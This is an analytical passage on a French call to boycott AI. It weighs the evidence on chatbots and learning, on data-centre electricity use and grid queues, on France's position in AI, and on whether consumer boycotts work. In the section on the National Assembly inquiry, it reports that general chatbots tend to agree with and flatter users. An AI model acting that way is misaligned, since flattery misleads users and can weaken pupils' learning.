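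In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested how chatbots affected learning among nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. During four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their books and notes. Compared with the book group, pupils using the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice, and those using the tutoring version did 127% better. In the exam that followed, which pupils took without AI, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the book group, while the tutoring group scored about the same as the book group.

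The pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer. They also didn't realise that they had learned less, so they had no reason to change their habits. But the 2023 chatbot solved these problems correctly only about half the time. Newer models make far fewer mistakes, which might help pupils who read the explanations but might also tempt the others to copy even more.

Adults can have the same problem. In an Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant didn't make the work significantly faster either. Programmers who asked it to explain things did better than those who let it write the code, although they chose their own approach and may simply have been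 more curious.

AI can also improve learning considerably. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor, with two groups doing these in opposite order. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. But the researchers had written the solutions into the tutor and told it to reveal one step at a time. They also tested the students immediately afterwards, and Harvard students are unusually well prepared to work alone.

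*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) tested a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which teachers guided pupils' use of a chatbot, mainly for English. Participants' scores improved by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large gain for a short programme. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional hours with a teacher.

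Pooling studies is of limited help. Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?*, combined 69 experiments and found that ChatGPT substantially improved academic performance and reduced mental effort. But they were concerned about the way many of the experiments assessed students at the end. If students can still use the chatbot during the final test, the result partly measures the chatbot's performance. Weidlich and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education: An effect in search of a cause*, added that many experiments are reported with too little detail about what students did with the tool or what the comparison group did instead.

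Trials that test people afterwards give more consistent results. People who can get the answer immediately tend to learn less, while those whose system makes them work for it can learn as much as they would with ordinary methods, or more. These findings support the signatories' decision to single out consumer tools, because a general chatbot normally just answers the question. They also give some support to the Lyon mathematicians who warn first-year students about repeated use, but they do not justify keeping all AI out of education.

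### The MIT brain recordings

A small experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has had far more publicity than any of these trials. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 54 adults from Boston-area universities to write short essays over three sessions. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and a third used neither. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity while they wrote.

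The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain moves together. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The researchers suggested that users were building up a "cognitive debt", in which saving effort now causes problems later.

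It is unsurprising that people don't remember an essay that a machine largely wrote, and lower brain activity during an easier task is not evidence of damage. The claim of a cognitive debt depends mostly on a fourth session, for which only 18 participants returned. In that session, people who had previously used ChatGPT wrote without it and still showed weaker brain connectivity than the unaided group.

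Kovanovic and Marrone, two Australian education researchers, offered a simpler explanation. The unaided group had already practised writing without help three times, while the former ChatGPT users were doing so for the first time. In early 2026 Stankovic and colleagues published a formal comment that also criticised the sample size, the analysis of the recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results. Kosmyna's team had asked journalists not to write that ChatGPT makes people stupid.

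### Is the loss lasting?

None of these experiments shows that young people lose an ability they once had. The Turkish pupils failed to learn some mathematics, but they could presumably still learn it from a book soon afterwards. To show a lasting loss, researchers would have to measure a skill, let people rely on AI for a long time, take the AI away, and see whether the skill returns with practice.

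The closest evidence comes from a study of experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. This looks like experts losing a skill within months. But the researchers didn't assign the AI at random, so a heavier workload or different patients might explain some of the fall. They also didn't test whether the doctors' performance recovered.

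Children could be more vulnerable than these doctors because they may never acquire the skill. A pupil who uses a chatbot for every essay from the age of eleven would have no earlier skill to regain. The worry is reasonable, but ChatGPT is too recent for anyone to have followed such a pupil through school.

### What the National Assembly's inquiry recommends

On 1 July 2026, two weeks after the June column, a cross-party National Assembly inquiry published *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances* (Chudeau and Calvez, 2026). Roger Chudeau, who chaired the inquiry, belongs to the far-right Rassemblement national, and Céline Calvez, who wrote the report, belongs to Macron's party. They want schools to put AI "au service des apprentissages" (at the service of learning), on certain conditions.

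Much like the trials, they distinguish general chatbots from specialised "Socratic" tools. General chatbots tend to give the right answer at once, agree with users and even flatter them. Socratic tools ask guiding questions, hold back part of the answer and ask pupils to explain their mistakes. Calvez prefers Socratic tools, with teachers in charge, and also wants pupils to keep learning together, since school is supposed to give them shared knowledge and teach them to deal with other people.

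The inquiry's best examples are of AI helping pupils whom ordinary lessons serve badly. AI can read a text aloud to a blind pupil, simplify it for one with a cognitive disability, or let a recently arrived child practise French before speaking in front of the teacher. The number of disabled pupils at school rose from 320,000 to 550,000 between 2017 and 2025, so the need is great. A boycott of every kind of AI would deprive these children of that help.

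Chudeau and Calvez also accept that AI raises specific fears, that schools should consider the documented harms of screens, and that the use of AI in education needs thorough evaluation. They say success depends on proper equipment and on training for teachers and pupils. But much of their evidence for the benefits comes from hearings and a visit to schools around Orléans and Tours, where they met teachers already using the tools. Those teachers can describe what is possible, but they are unlikely to be typical.

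### Emotional dependence

The signatories' worry about emotional dependence has less research behind it. Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or voice, and to personal or impersonal conversations. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The study also had no group that went without ChatGPT.

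OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that meant more than a million people. Only OpenAI has the conversations, so outsiders can't easily check whether its definition is too narrow. Neither figure is very informative about teenagers, the group the signatories worry about most.

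### How the claims stand

Whether AI will eliminate millions of jobs is still an open question. Nothing on that scale had happened by late 2026, and figures on jobs' exposure to AI cannot predict whether it will. Evidence from France, Denmark and the United States supports the more modest claim that beginners in exposed occupations are finding it harder to get hired, but how much of this is due to AI is still uncertain.

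The evidence partly supports the claim about young people's thinking. Chatbots that give answers can reduce how much people learn, and this finding is firmer than any about jobs because it is backed by randomised trials. Neither a lasting loss of ability nor excessive AI use among young people in general has been proven.

Emotional dependence is real for some users, but whether chatbots cause it or mainly attract people who are already lonely is open.

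## Data centres, French electricity and the fear of falling behind

The June signatories fear that data centres take green electricity from other sectors, while Carbon fears that holding AI back at home would leave France behind. Each new data centre makes it harder to replace petrol and gas if France is short of clean power, but if it has power to spare, electricity is one of its few advantages over richer competitors.

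### A record surplus

French power stations produced 547.5 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to RTE's *Bilan électrique 2025* (2026), the yearly review by the company that runs the high-voltage grid. Just over 95% of it was low-carbon, mostly nuclear. Consumption was only about 451 TWh, roughly 6% below its level before the pandemic and the energy crisis. France exported a record 92.3 TWh more than it imported, about as much as Belgium uses in a year.

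France was a net exporter of electricity almost 99% of the time, which suggests that its annual surplus did not mask frequent shortages on winter evenings. Too much electricity was a more common problem. Wholesale prices fell below zero for 513 hours, and wind and solar farms held back about 3 TWh of output at those times.

Data centres use little of this electricity so far. *La consommation d’électricité des data centers en 2024* (SDES, 2026), from the environment ministry's statistics office, reports that the 471 centres that each use more than a gigawatt-hour a year used 4.3 TWh in total. That is about 1% of national consumption, though the centres' use grew by 7% in a year. Baldassin, Urvoy-Keller and Lopez Pacheco (2026) cite a figure from ADEME, the state's ecological transition agency, of 8.26 TWh for 350 centres, and complain about the lack of estimates based on actual consumption.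 Even the higher figure is under 2% of national consumption. Both figures cover all kinds of computing, including film streaming and company records, so AI's share is smaller.

On these numbers, the signatories' claim is wrong for France as a whole today. Someone who buys an electric car will have low-carbon electricity to charge it whether or not a data centre opens.

France is slow to give up fossil fuels, which still supply 56% of the energy it consumes, compared with 27% for electricity. RTE's *La consommation d'électricité* (2025), a ten-year forecast, gives reasons for the delay other than data centres taking the electricity. Sales of electric cars stalled after the state tightened its purchase subsidies. Sales of the heat pumps that replace a boiler fell from 310,000 in 2023 to about 185,000 in 2024, when few people were building homes and renovation grants were uncertain.

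### What a one-gigawatt site would use

The signatories' claim may become more accurate, because planned sites are far larger than existing ones. By mid-2025 the government had identified four sites that could each take between 700 megawatts and 1 gigawatt.

A gigawatt (GW) measures power at a given moment. A site that drew 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of the year would use 8.76 TWh. Data centres rarely run at their maximum, so suppose that it averages 80% of capacity:

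1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ 7 TWh a year

RTE's figures for other uses give a sense of the scale:

| Compared with | TWh a year | The site's 7 TWh as a share |
|---|---|---|
| French consumption, 2025 | 451 | 1.6% |
| French net exports, 2025 | 92.3 | 8% |
| 8 million electric vehicles, expected by 2030 if France meets its targets | 15 | 47% |
| All heat pumps in French homes, 2023 | just over 10 | nearly 70% |

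One such site would use as much electricity as 3.7 million electric cars, so the signatories' worry is understandable. But France could power both the site and all 8 million cars with the electricity it now exports, and still have about 70 TWh left.

Thirteen such sites would use up the surplus, and developers have reserved connections for more than that. The Shift Project, a think tank that works on decarbonisation, studied these reservations in *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026). Its figures, as reported in Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026), rise from 5 GW at the end of 2024 to 14 GW in November 2025 and nearly 21 GW in October 2026. Breizh-Info is a partisan site, but the November 2025 figure matches RTE's. If developers built all 21 GW and ran the sites at 80% of capacity, they would use about 147 TWh a year.

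Data centres won't use all the power reserved for them soon. Some developers reserve capacity in several places for a single project, and RTE expects a new centre to take about ten years to reach full load. Even its high forecast is based on developers completing only about 60% of the data centres due by 2030, and on these using an average of 20% of their reserved power. RTE therefore expects data centres on dedicated sites to use 10 to 15 TWh in 2030 and 21 to 32 TWh in 2035. But it published that forecast in December 2025, and reservations have grown by half since then, so the upper figures now look more likely.

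Other sectors will also want the surplus. If France meets its climate targets, RTE expects consumption of 580 TWh in 2035, which is more than the country produced in 2025. Electricity would then be scarce unless production also grew. It has been growing, and solar output alone rose by 8 TWh in 2025. The competition the signatories describe is therefore most likely in the 2030s, and only if drivers and factories switch to electricity much faster than they do now. In RTE's slower scenario, consumption reaches only 505 TWh.

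Even when there is enough electricity for everyone, a large new buyer such as a data centre tends to push up the wholesale price, and more expensive electricity makes heat pumps less attractive compared with gas boilers. In 2025 the French price averaged 61 euros per megawatt-hour, far below German or Italian prices, because low-carbon power was abundant. Data centres could erode that advantage. But buyers who use power steadily, day and night, also help pay for nuclear stations that would otherwise have to reduce their output.

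### Where the grid is full

A national electricity surplus doesn't help a factory if the local lines can't carry any more power. Where lines are full, one user can displace another, and the way RTE allocates connections makes this worse.

Large users, typically those needing more than 40 megawatts, connect directly to RTE's grid. A developer applies and pays 42,000 euros, which is very little for a project of this size. RTE replies with an offer that sets out the work, a maximum cost and a timetable. If the developer accepts it within three months and can show control of the land, the project joins the queue and RTE guarantees it the capacity. Most of the permits and much of the financing come later. A developer who runs into trouble can suspend the project for up to two years and keep its place in the queue.

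Suppose a substation can supply another 200 megawatts and a data-centre developer reserves all of it. A glassmaker then asks for 50 megawatts to replace gas furnaces with electric ones. The glassmaker has to keep burning gas until RTE reinforces the grid or the developer gives up its reservation. This is the delay to decarbonisation that the signatories describe, and it can happen even if nobody builds the data centre.

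RTE calls the result "saturation administrative" because reservations fill the grid's capacity before actual electricity use does. It plans to replace "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served", under which it would judge how advanced each project is. The Shift Project gave a similar warning in November 2026. LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA en France* (2026) reported the group's concern that reservations for AI data centres compete with plans to decarbonise industry.

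The problem is worst around Paris. The region accounts for 56% of the roughly 160 data centres surveyed for *Pour un numérique soutenable* (2026), the annual study by the telecoms regulator Arcep, and over 70% of their electricity consumption. In the most crowded areas, operators wait up to nine years for a grid connection, longer than it takes to get permits and build the site (Loupia, 2026, *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu'à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center*). The region's planning agency partly blames "phantom" projects that hold places in the queue. It also thinks data centres in the region could have 6.5 to 8 GW of installed power by 2040 (Raby, 2026, *Les data centers pourraient mobiliser l'équivalent de huit réacteurs nucléaires*).

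Grid capacity is tighter in some smaller countries. Saillofest (2026) found in *Les réseaux peuvent-ils absorber les centres de données de l'IA ?* that planned data centres in Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the national grids can carry at peak load. The signatories' argument would apply to the whole of both countries.

Even in the French queue, data centres are only part of the problem. In November 2025 they held 14 of the 30 GW reserved, while hydrogen plants held 9.5 GW and other industry 6.5 GW. Many of the industrial projects have a guaranteed connection but are not going ahead because demand is weak, foreign competition is strong or energy costs too much. RTE concludes that France could meet its electrification targets for the next decade mostly by completing projects that already have access. Home chargers and heat pumps generally use the local distribution network,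 so they don't wait in this queue.

### Emissions at home and abroad

The signatories' argument is stronger if it is about people abroad, who would lose the green electricity that France now exports. These exports mostly replace power from gas and coal in neighbouring countries. RTE estimates that they avoided 27 million tonnes of CO2 in 2025, half of it in Italy. That is about 0.29 million tonnes per terawatt-hour exported.

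A French data centre can run on nuclear power and still raise European emissions. If a one-gigawatt site uses 7 TWh that would otherwise have been exported, foreign power stations have to make up the difference. At the average rate, they would emit about 2 million tonnes more CO2. The site's own power would account for only about 140,000 tonnes at the average intensity of French electricity. The calculation is rough because the last few terawatt-hours exported may replace a different mix of power from the average.

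The effect on emissions also depends on where the computing would otherwise take place. The carbon content of Polish electricity was 17.6 times that of French electricity in 2024, according to Arcep's *Intelligence artificielle générative* (2026). Moving work from Poland to France saves emissions even after allowing for lost electricity exports. ADEME's *IA générative, comment quantifier les impacts ?* (2026) therefore supports bringing data centres to France, provided that they replace computing done abroad. It estimates that two-thirds of French digital use depends on foreign data centres, mostly in countries with much dirtier electricity. The Groupe de travail numérique sur l’électrification des usages (2026), a working group set up by the government, also thinks France would do better to host more of its own computing. It puts the foreign share at more than half and expects it to reach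 two-thirds on current trends.

ADEME's condition is demanding, because a new centre that trains a model nobody would otherwise have trained replaces nothing. The Shift Project (2025) describes a loop in which demand leads firms to build more capacity, which makes new uses possible. It estimates that, on current trends, the world's data centres could use up to 1,500 TWh a year by 2030 and emit 920 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, up to twice what France emits. ADEME, more cautious, puts world consumption at 485 TWh in 2025 and thinks it could double by 2030. Even that would be a lot of extra electricity, and much of it will come from fossil fuels.

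The industry often replies that AI will save more emissions than it causes, for instance by making factories and buildings more efficient. ADEME accepts that some of these applications bring a net gain, but they are a minority and so far mostly don't use generative AI, which causes most of the impact. Their savings therefore do little to justify generative AI.

### Water, metals and one person's share

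The centres in Arcep's survey drew 575,000 cubic metres of water directly in 2024, nearly all of it drinking water. That is roughly what 10,000 people use at home in a year. France Datacenter's *Plaidoyer pour un numérique utile, responsable et ancré dans les territoires* (2026), an industry lobby brochure, puts the sector's share of all French water withdrawals at 0.0023%. That share is negligible nationally, but water can't easily be moved from a wet region to a dry one, and Arcep warns that a centre can cause conflict with other users nearby. The figures exclude the water that power stations need to produce the centres' electricity.

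Hardware deserves more attention than it gets in the French dispute. Green IT (2025), an association that measures the effects of digital technology, assessed AI over its whole life cycle, from making the chips to disposing of them. Global warming made up only 31% of the total impact, and the depletion of metals and other resources was among the other main effects. French nuclear power does not reduce the mining needed to make the hardware. The association estimates that sales of processors used for AI will grow from 9 million in 2025 to 61 million in 2030. Arcep's *Où se cachent les impacts environnementaux de l’IA ?* (2026) adds that people may replace phones and computers sooner to run AI features.

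It is difficult to say how much electricity one person saves by giving up a chatbot, since firms publish no environmental information for 84% of AI models, according to Arcep. In 2025 Google said the median text question to Gemini uses 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the average one to ChatGPT uses 0.34. At 0.3 watt-hours each, someone who asks twenty questions a day uses about 2.2 kilowatt-hours a year, which an average electric car uses in less than half a day.

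About 48% of French people used generative AI in 2025, or roughly 30 million. If all of them asked twenty questions a day and then stopped, they would save around 0.07 TWh a year, 1% of what the one-gigawatt site would use. This estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out training, and because images, videos and long tasks by AI agents need far more energy than a short answer. If the average user needed fifty times as much energy, the saving would be about half of the site's consumption. The saving therefore depends mostly on what people use AI for, and the signatories' call doesn't distinguish between uses.

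If French people's chatbots follow the general pattern for digital services, two-thirds of the computing happens abroad, so giving up chatbots would free little French electricity for heat pumps. But each kilowatt-hour saved abroad would do more for the climate than one saved in France, because the electricity abroad is dirtier.

People who want to reduce their footprint without giving up AI could choose a smaller model. Arcep and a state digital-expertise unit tested models and found that some answer as well as much larger ones while using less energy. ADEME also wants people to be able to switch off the AI features that firms add to ordinary services, which would help the many users who never asked for them.

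### Is France behind?

France is well behind the United States in making AI models. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from the whole of Europe. Bruno Retailleau, one of the presidential candidates who want to abolish the precautionary principle, uses American tools himself. In *Sur l’IA, nous avons une fenêtre de tir de deux ans* (2026), a July interview on his party's website, he said that he used ChatGPT and Claude every day and would "soon" use Vibe, from the French company Mistral.

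Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is nevertheless a serious company. In September 2025 it raised 1.7 billion euros in a round led by ASML, a Dutch firm that makes chipmaking machines. Retailleau's other French champion, Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models, has French founders but is based in New York.

France also has little computing capacity. France Datacenter counted 714 MW installed in 2024 and expects about 2.3 GW by 2030, of which AI would use 35 to 40%. ADEME's count, cited by Baldassin and colleagues, is much higher at 2.6 GW, presumably because it includes more kinds of site. A one-gigawatt site would be a very large addition on either count.

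Most of the reported investment in French data centres is promised rather than spent. The government's working group refers to 109 billion euros announced at summits in 2025. France Datacenter says investors put 69 billion dollars into French data centres that year, but this seems high given the small capacity installed so far and probably includes money not yet spent. Much of the money would build capacity for foreign firms. According to Breizh-Info's account of the Shift Project study, French companies hold only 9% of the data-centre capacity reserved in France.

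That last figure matters for Carbon's warning. A foreign-owned data centre brings construction work, local taxes and some technical jobs, but it does not give France a competitive AI model, and the owner can rent the computers to customers anywhere. If being "ahead" means owning the technology, France could build as many data centres as its grid can supply and remain just as far behind.

Public money is on a different scale from these announcements. The state has set aside nearly 2.5 billion euros for AI in its France 2030 investment plan. In June 2026, Lecornu's government released 655 million euros for using AI in public administration. This money could help French suppliers if ministries buy from them, but a ministry that buys American software will deepen France's dependence on American technology.

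The government's Prométhée plan goes further and aims to catch up through computing power. In Atlantico's *Compétition mondiale sur l’IA, la France dans un corner auto-infligé* (2026), the economist Julien Pillot doubts that it will succeed. The article lists three obstacles: dependence on foreign technology, a lack of funding, and American giants that capture the value. More electricity would remove none of them, though it might make France more attractive to investors.

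### The two-year window

Retailleau thinks France has two years to act before it falls decisively behind. He wants AI to be "le nucléaire du XXIe siècle" (the nuclear power of the 21st century), and proposes a minister for AI, tax breaks for companies that invest in it, and French-controlled data centres with a capacity of 1 GW in 2030 and 4 GW in 2035.

He gives no reason for the figure of two years, and his own timetable doesn't fit it. The window would close in July 2028, two years before his first data-centre target, in 2030. A president elected in spring 2027 would have little more than a year left. Grid connections near Paris can take up to nine years, so meeting even the 2030 target would depend on choosing sites where the grid has room.

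The money is also modest for such an urgent race. Retailleau would spend about 25 billion euros over five years, and complains that four American giants invested 600 billion dollars in the previous year. At 80% of capacity, his 4 GW would use 28 TWh a year, nearly as much as RTE's high forecast for all dedicated data centres in France in 2035. France could probably supply that, but it would add to the competition for electricity that the signatories fear.

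The deadline still has a sound argument behind it. AI firms use their current models to help build the next ones, and a large customer base pays for further research, so an early lead can grow. Latecomers may then find the best engineers, chips and customers already taken. But by the same reasoning, France may already be too late to match the Americans in the largest models. Retailleau partly accepts this, since he says France will need Europe for the most advanced models.

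His position on schools is closer to the signatories' than one might expect. He would let pupils use AI only from the lycée, at about fifteen, and wants more teaching of the humanities and critical thinking. He evidently doesn't believe that keeping younger teenagers away from chatbots would make France lose the AI race, and it is hard to see why adults giving them up at home would.

### Would a boycott hurt French firms?

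The boycott would mostly take business from American companies. Mistral would lose some too, but the direct harm would probably be small because it sells mainly to businesses and public bodies, which the boycott hardly affects. It might also lose some publicity and user feedback, which are useful to a young company.

The boycott wouldn't help Mistral either, because it gives people no reason to switch to a European assistant. Retailleau's "Buy European First", under which public bodies would favour European suppliers, is much better suited to helping the company.

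The larger economic gains from AI also depend mainly on its use at work. Arcep cites a 2024 report by a government commission, led by Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion, which estimated that automating some tasks could double France's annual growth. After ten years, national income would be 250 to 420 billion euros higher. Even if this optimistic forecast is right, France would lose very little of the gain if people stopped using chatbots for personal tasks such as planning holidays.

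An indirect effect is more plausible. If the boycott made AI unpopular, employees might resist AI and towns might oppose data centres. RTE lists local moratoriums among the factors that could keep data-centre electricity consumption low, along with the bursting of a financial bubble and better terms in other European countries. Hostility in France would hurt a French firm more than an American one. But public distrust has many causes, and it would be hard to show that this boycott had added to it.

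Depending on American tools has its own risks, as France discovered a week before Le Monde published the call. On 12 June 2026 the White House restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and overnight European companies lost a tool that many had begun to rely on. Washington later restored access. In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that the episode showed how much Europe stands to lose through its dependence. People who had already given up such tools lost nothing, but companies that needed them would have been better off with a good European alternative. This is the strongest reason for France to build AI as well as use it.

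### Does regulation explain the lag?

Retailleau contrasts American investment with a Europe that "débat, réglemente" (debates, regulates), and Carbon blames precaution. But the AI Act can't have caused much of the gap. American firms were already leading when the EU adopted it in 2024, and legislators have since postponed its main obligations for high-risk systems. It also applies to American firms that sell in Europe.

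Older rules may have done more damage. In a 2022 study of apps in Google's store, Janssen and colleagues found that the EU's data protection law led about a third of them to disappear and roughly halved the number of new ones. This supports Guillou's point about inventions that nobody ever sees, although some of the apps that disappeared may have deserved to go, since many collected data without good reason.

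Britain is a rough comparison, since it is outside the AI Act but kept similar data protection rules. According to the AI Index, private investment in AI in 2024 was about 4.5 billion dollars in Britain and 109 billion in the United States. Being outside the Act was not enough to close the gap. American firms have a huge home market with one main language, much more venture capital, and profits from search engines, advertising and cloud computing to invest in AI. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi blamed regulation, but also a fragmented market and too little finance for growing companies.

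The queue for grid connections is probably the best French example of a rule that holds back AI. It delays data centres as well as the factories that compete with them for connections, and it has nothing to do with precaution. In May 2025 the energy regulator approved a faster procedure for sites needing between 400 megawatts and 1 gigawatt, which steers them towards places where the grid has enough capacity. This should help the largest AI projects, but a glassmaker that needs 50 megawatts would not qualify.

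## July 2026: can a consumer boycott work?

On 10 July 2026, three weeks after the call in Le Monde, Matthieu Legouge asked in Clubic whether boycotting AI was the best way to fight it. He found the signatories' position understandable and their diagnosis "difficile à balayer" (hard to dismiss), but thought they might be missing their real target. Anyone can decide never to open ChatGPT, but it is much harder to avoid the AI that firms build into everyday products. Businesses also buy AI, so the general public is only part of the market.

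The point about everyday products is correct, but it doesn't count against the June call, which didn't cover them. Someone who stops using Gemini but keeps using Google's search engine has complied with the call, even though Google still earns advertising money from the searches.

A consumer boycott can reach most of ChatGPT's subscribers but only a minority of Copilot's. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Of the people with a paid ChatGPT plan, 79% paid for it themselves, compared with 28% for Microsoft's Copilot. Employers or schools paid for the rest. These figures leave out companies that pay to build OpenAI's models into their own products. OpenAI's business sales more than doubled between July and September, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue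 nears $70B*.

### What a million departures would cost

Suppose that a million French people give up ChatGPT for a year, that 5% of them were subscribers, and that each subscriber paid 20 euros a month:

1,000,000 × 5% × €20 × 12 months = €12 million a year

Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current rate) was about 50 billion dollars. Mills had put it at nearly 70 billion in September, but that figure counted sales through partners in full. At 1.15 dollars to the euro, the boycotters would cost OpenAI about 0.03% of its revenue, which it earns in about two and a half hours.

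None of these inputs is a French measurement. The million is arbitrary. The 5% is close to the worldwide share in February 2026, when ChatGPT had more than 50 million individual subscribers among 900 million weekly users. But 25% of the ChatGPT users in Zou's survey paid for a personal plan, and French users may be closer to the Americans than to the world average. Changing the assumptions gives these results:

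| Change to the example | Loss a year, in euros | Share of OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 million | 0.03% |
| Everyone comes back after a month | 1 million | 0.002% |
| 25% were subscribers | 60 million | 0.14% |
| Ten million people leave | 120 million | 0.28% |
| All one million were subscribers | 240 million | 0.55% |
| All 30 million French users of generative AI leave, and 25% were subscribers | 1.8 billion | 4.1% |

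The scenario in the last row is impossible, since many of those 30 million people use something other than ChatGPT. Even if it happened, OpenAI would lose only 4% of its revenue. For it to lose a tenth, about 21 million subscribers paying 20 dollars a month would have to cancel, far more than could come from France.

OpenAI's loss would be a little smaller than the table shows, because French consumer prices normally include 20% VAT. If the 20 euros includes VAT, OpenAI loses 10 million euros in the basic example and the French state loses the other 2 million.

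The other 950,000 people in the example paid nothing, and their questions used OpenAI's computing power. If each cost more than about one euro a month to serve, OpenAI saves more from their departure than the 12 million euros it loses in subscriptions. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised this problem and wondered whether to stop using the free version at all. The commenter also noted that investors may lose confidence in a firm whose users are leaving. Free users may also subscribe later, and their conversations can help to improve the software, but the loss of a million users would barely show in OpenAI's accounts.

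### When customers do leave

Consumers can seriously damage a company. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Elon Musk's politics reduced Tesla's US sales by 1 million to 1.26 million cars between October 2022, when he bought Twitter, and April 2025. Without that effect, sales would have been 67% to 83% higher.

They used monthly car registrations to compare how sales changed in more Democratic and more Republican counties. This helps separate the effect of Musk's politics from problems that put off buyers everywhere, such as a lack of new models. The size of the estimate depends on what is assumed would have happened otherwise. Democratic counties had been turning to Tesla faster than Republican ones before October 2022, and one version assumes that this would have continued. Another, which compares Teslas with other electric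 and hybrid cars, gave similar results.

Nearly every lost Tesla sale became a sale of another electric or hybrid car, and rival manufacturers sold 17% to 22% more of them. The boycott hurt Musk, but it would not have worked as a way to reduce electric car sales overall.

Other boycotts have had much less effect on sales. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, an American maker of Latin food, praised President Trump, and opponents called for a boycott. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022) used shopping records from 33,486 households, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* (2023). Goya's sales rose by 22% over two weeks because Trump's supporters organised a "buycott", deliberately buying its products. After three weeks the researchers could no longer detect any increase. Latino customers, the most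 valuable to the company, had not cut their purchases.

Only 7% of American households regularly bought Goya products, so few people could boycott them, whereas anyone could join the buycott. The French signatories have an advantage, since about half the population already uses generative AI. But Tuchman also points out that other people can see a family's car or the logo on a shirt but not the brand of beans it buys, and chatbot use is more like the beans. Tuchman also found that the music service Spotify kept gaining subscribers despite a boycott. Spotify is probably the closest of these companies to OpenAI, because it too sells a monthly subscription that people use mostly in private.

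### Pressure without lost sales

A boycott can succeed even if most customers ignore it. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) examined 133 American boycotts from 1990 to 2005, each covered by at least one of five large newspapers. According to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), the targets' share prices fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement, and by 0.7% for each further day of national coverage. Results varied so widely around the 0.5% average that many companies' shares must have risen.

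King also cites earlier estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. The figure is encouraging for activists, but it excludes boycotts that newspapers did not cover.

The June column had 150 signatories, many of them famous, but King's results suggest that famous names are of limited use. Boycotts with celebrity support received more press coverage, but the support made no difference to the initial fall in the share price. Large, formal organisations were also better at keeping a boycott in the news, and the June signatories had no established organisation of that kind running a campaign.

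An earlier study by King and the sociologist Sarah Soule covered 342 American protests between 1962 and 1990. BYU News' *Stock prices drop when protests make headlines* reports that the researchers expected large protests and boycotts to harm share prices most, but found that neither had an effect. Share prices fell when protests received press coverage. So a call in Le Monde may affect AI firms' reputation even if few people delete an app.

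But for a boycott to work, the company needs to be able to do something about the complaint. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement it considered racist. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend more with minority businesses. OpenAI could change a contract or pay some authors, but it can't satisfy people who want the public to stop using chatbots altogether. The June call also targeted every AI firm at once, so each could leave it to the others to respond.

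Share prices are of limited use here because OpenAI did not have one in June 2026, although reports that month said it had filed papers for a possible stock-market listing. A firm about to sell shares has a particular reason to worry about bad publicity, and American campaigners against ChatGPT used the occasion to issue a new statement, as Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* describes.

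Employees can put pressure on a firm too. In 2018 Google decided not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested. They were objecting to the work, not reacting to a loss of customers. A consumer boycott might encourage such employees or make recruitment harder, but King's research doesn't measure this. A French column is more likely to trouble an engineer at Mistral in Paris than one at OpenAI in San Francisco.

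There is better evidence that boycotts influence politicians. After boycotts in the United States, politicians return a larger share of the targeted firm's campaign contributions, Congress invites the firm to fewer hearings, and the firm wins fewer government contracts. French rules on political money are very different, but a French minister may also prefer not to appear beside an unpopular company. American campaigns against companies have tended to achieve more when the state supported them or the press examined the target closely. This suggests the signatories were right to ask for laws as well as a boycott. The legal routes to the same ends became clearer in the autumn.

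Finally, people may change their habits because others are doing so. In a 2017 experiment by the psychologists Gregg Sparkman and Gregory Walton, 34% of café customers who read that people were starting to eat less meat ordered a meatless lunch, compared with 17% of those who read only that some people ate little meat. People who refuse AI could benefit from the same effect, since even a small minority can truthfully say that it is growing.

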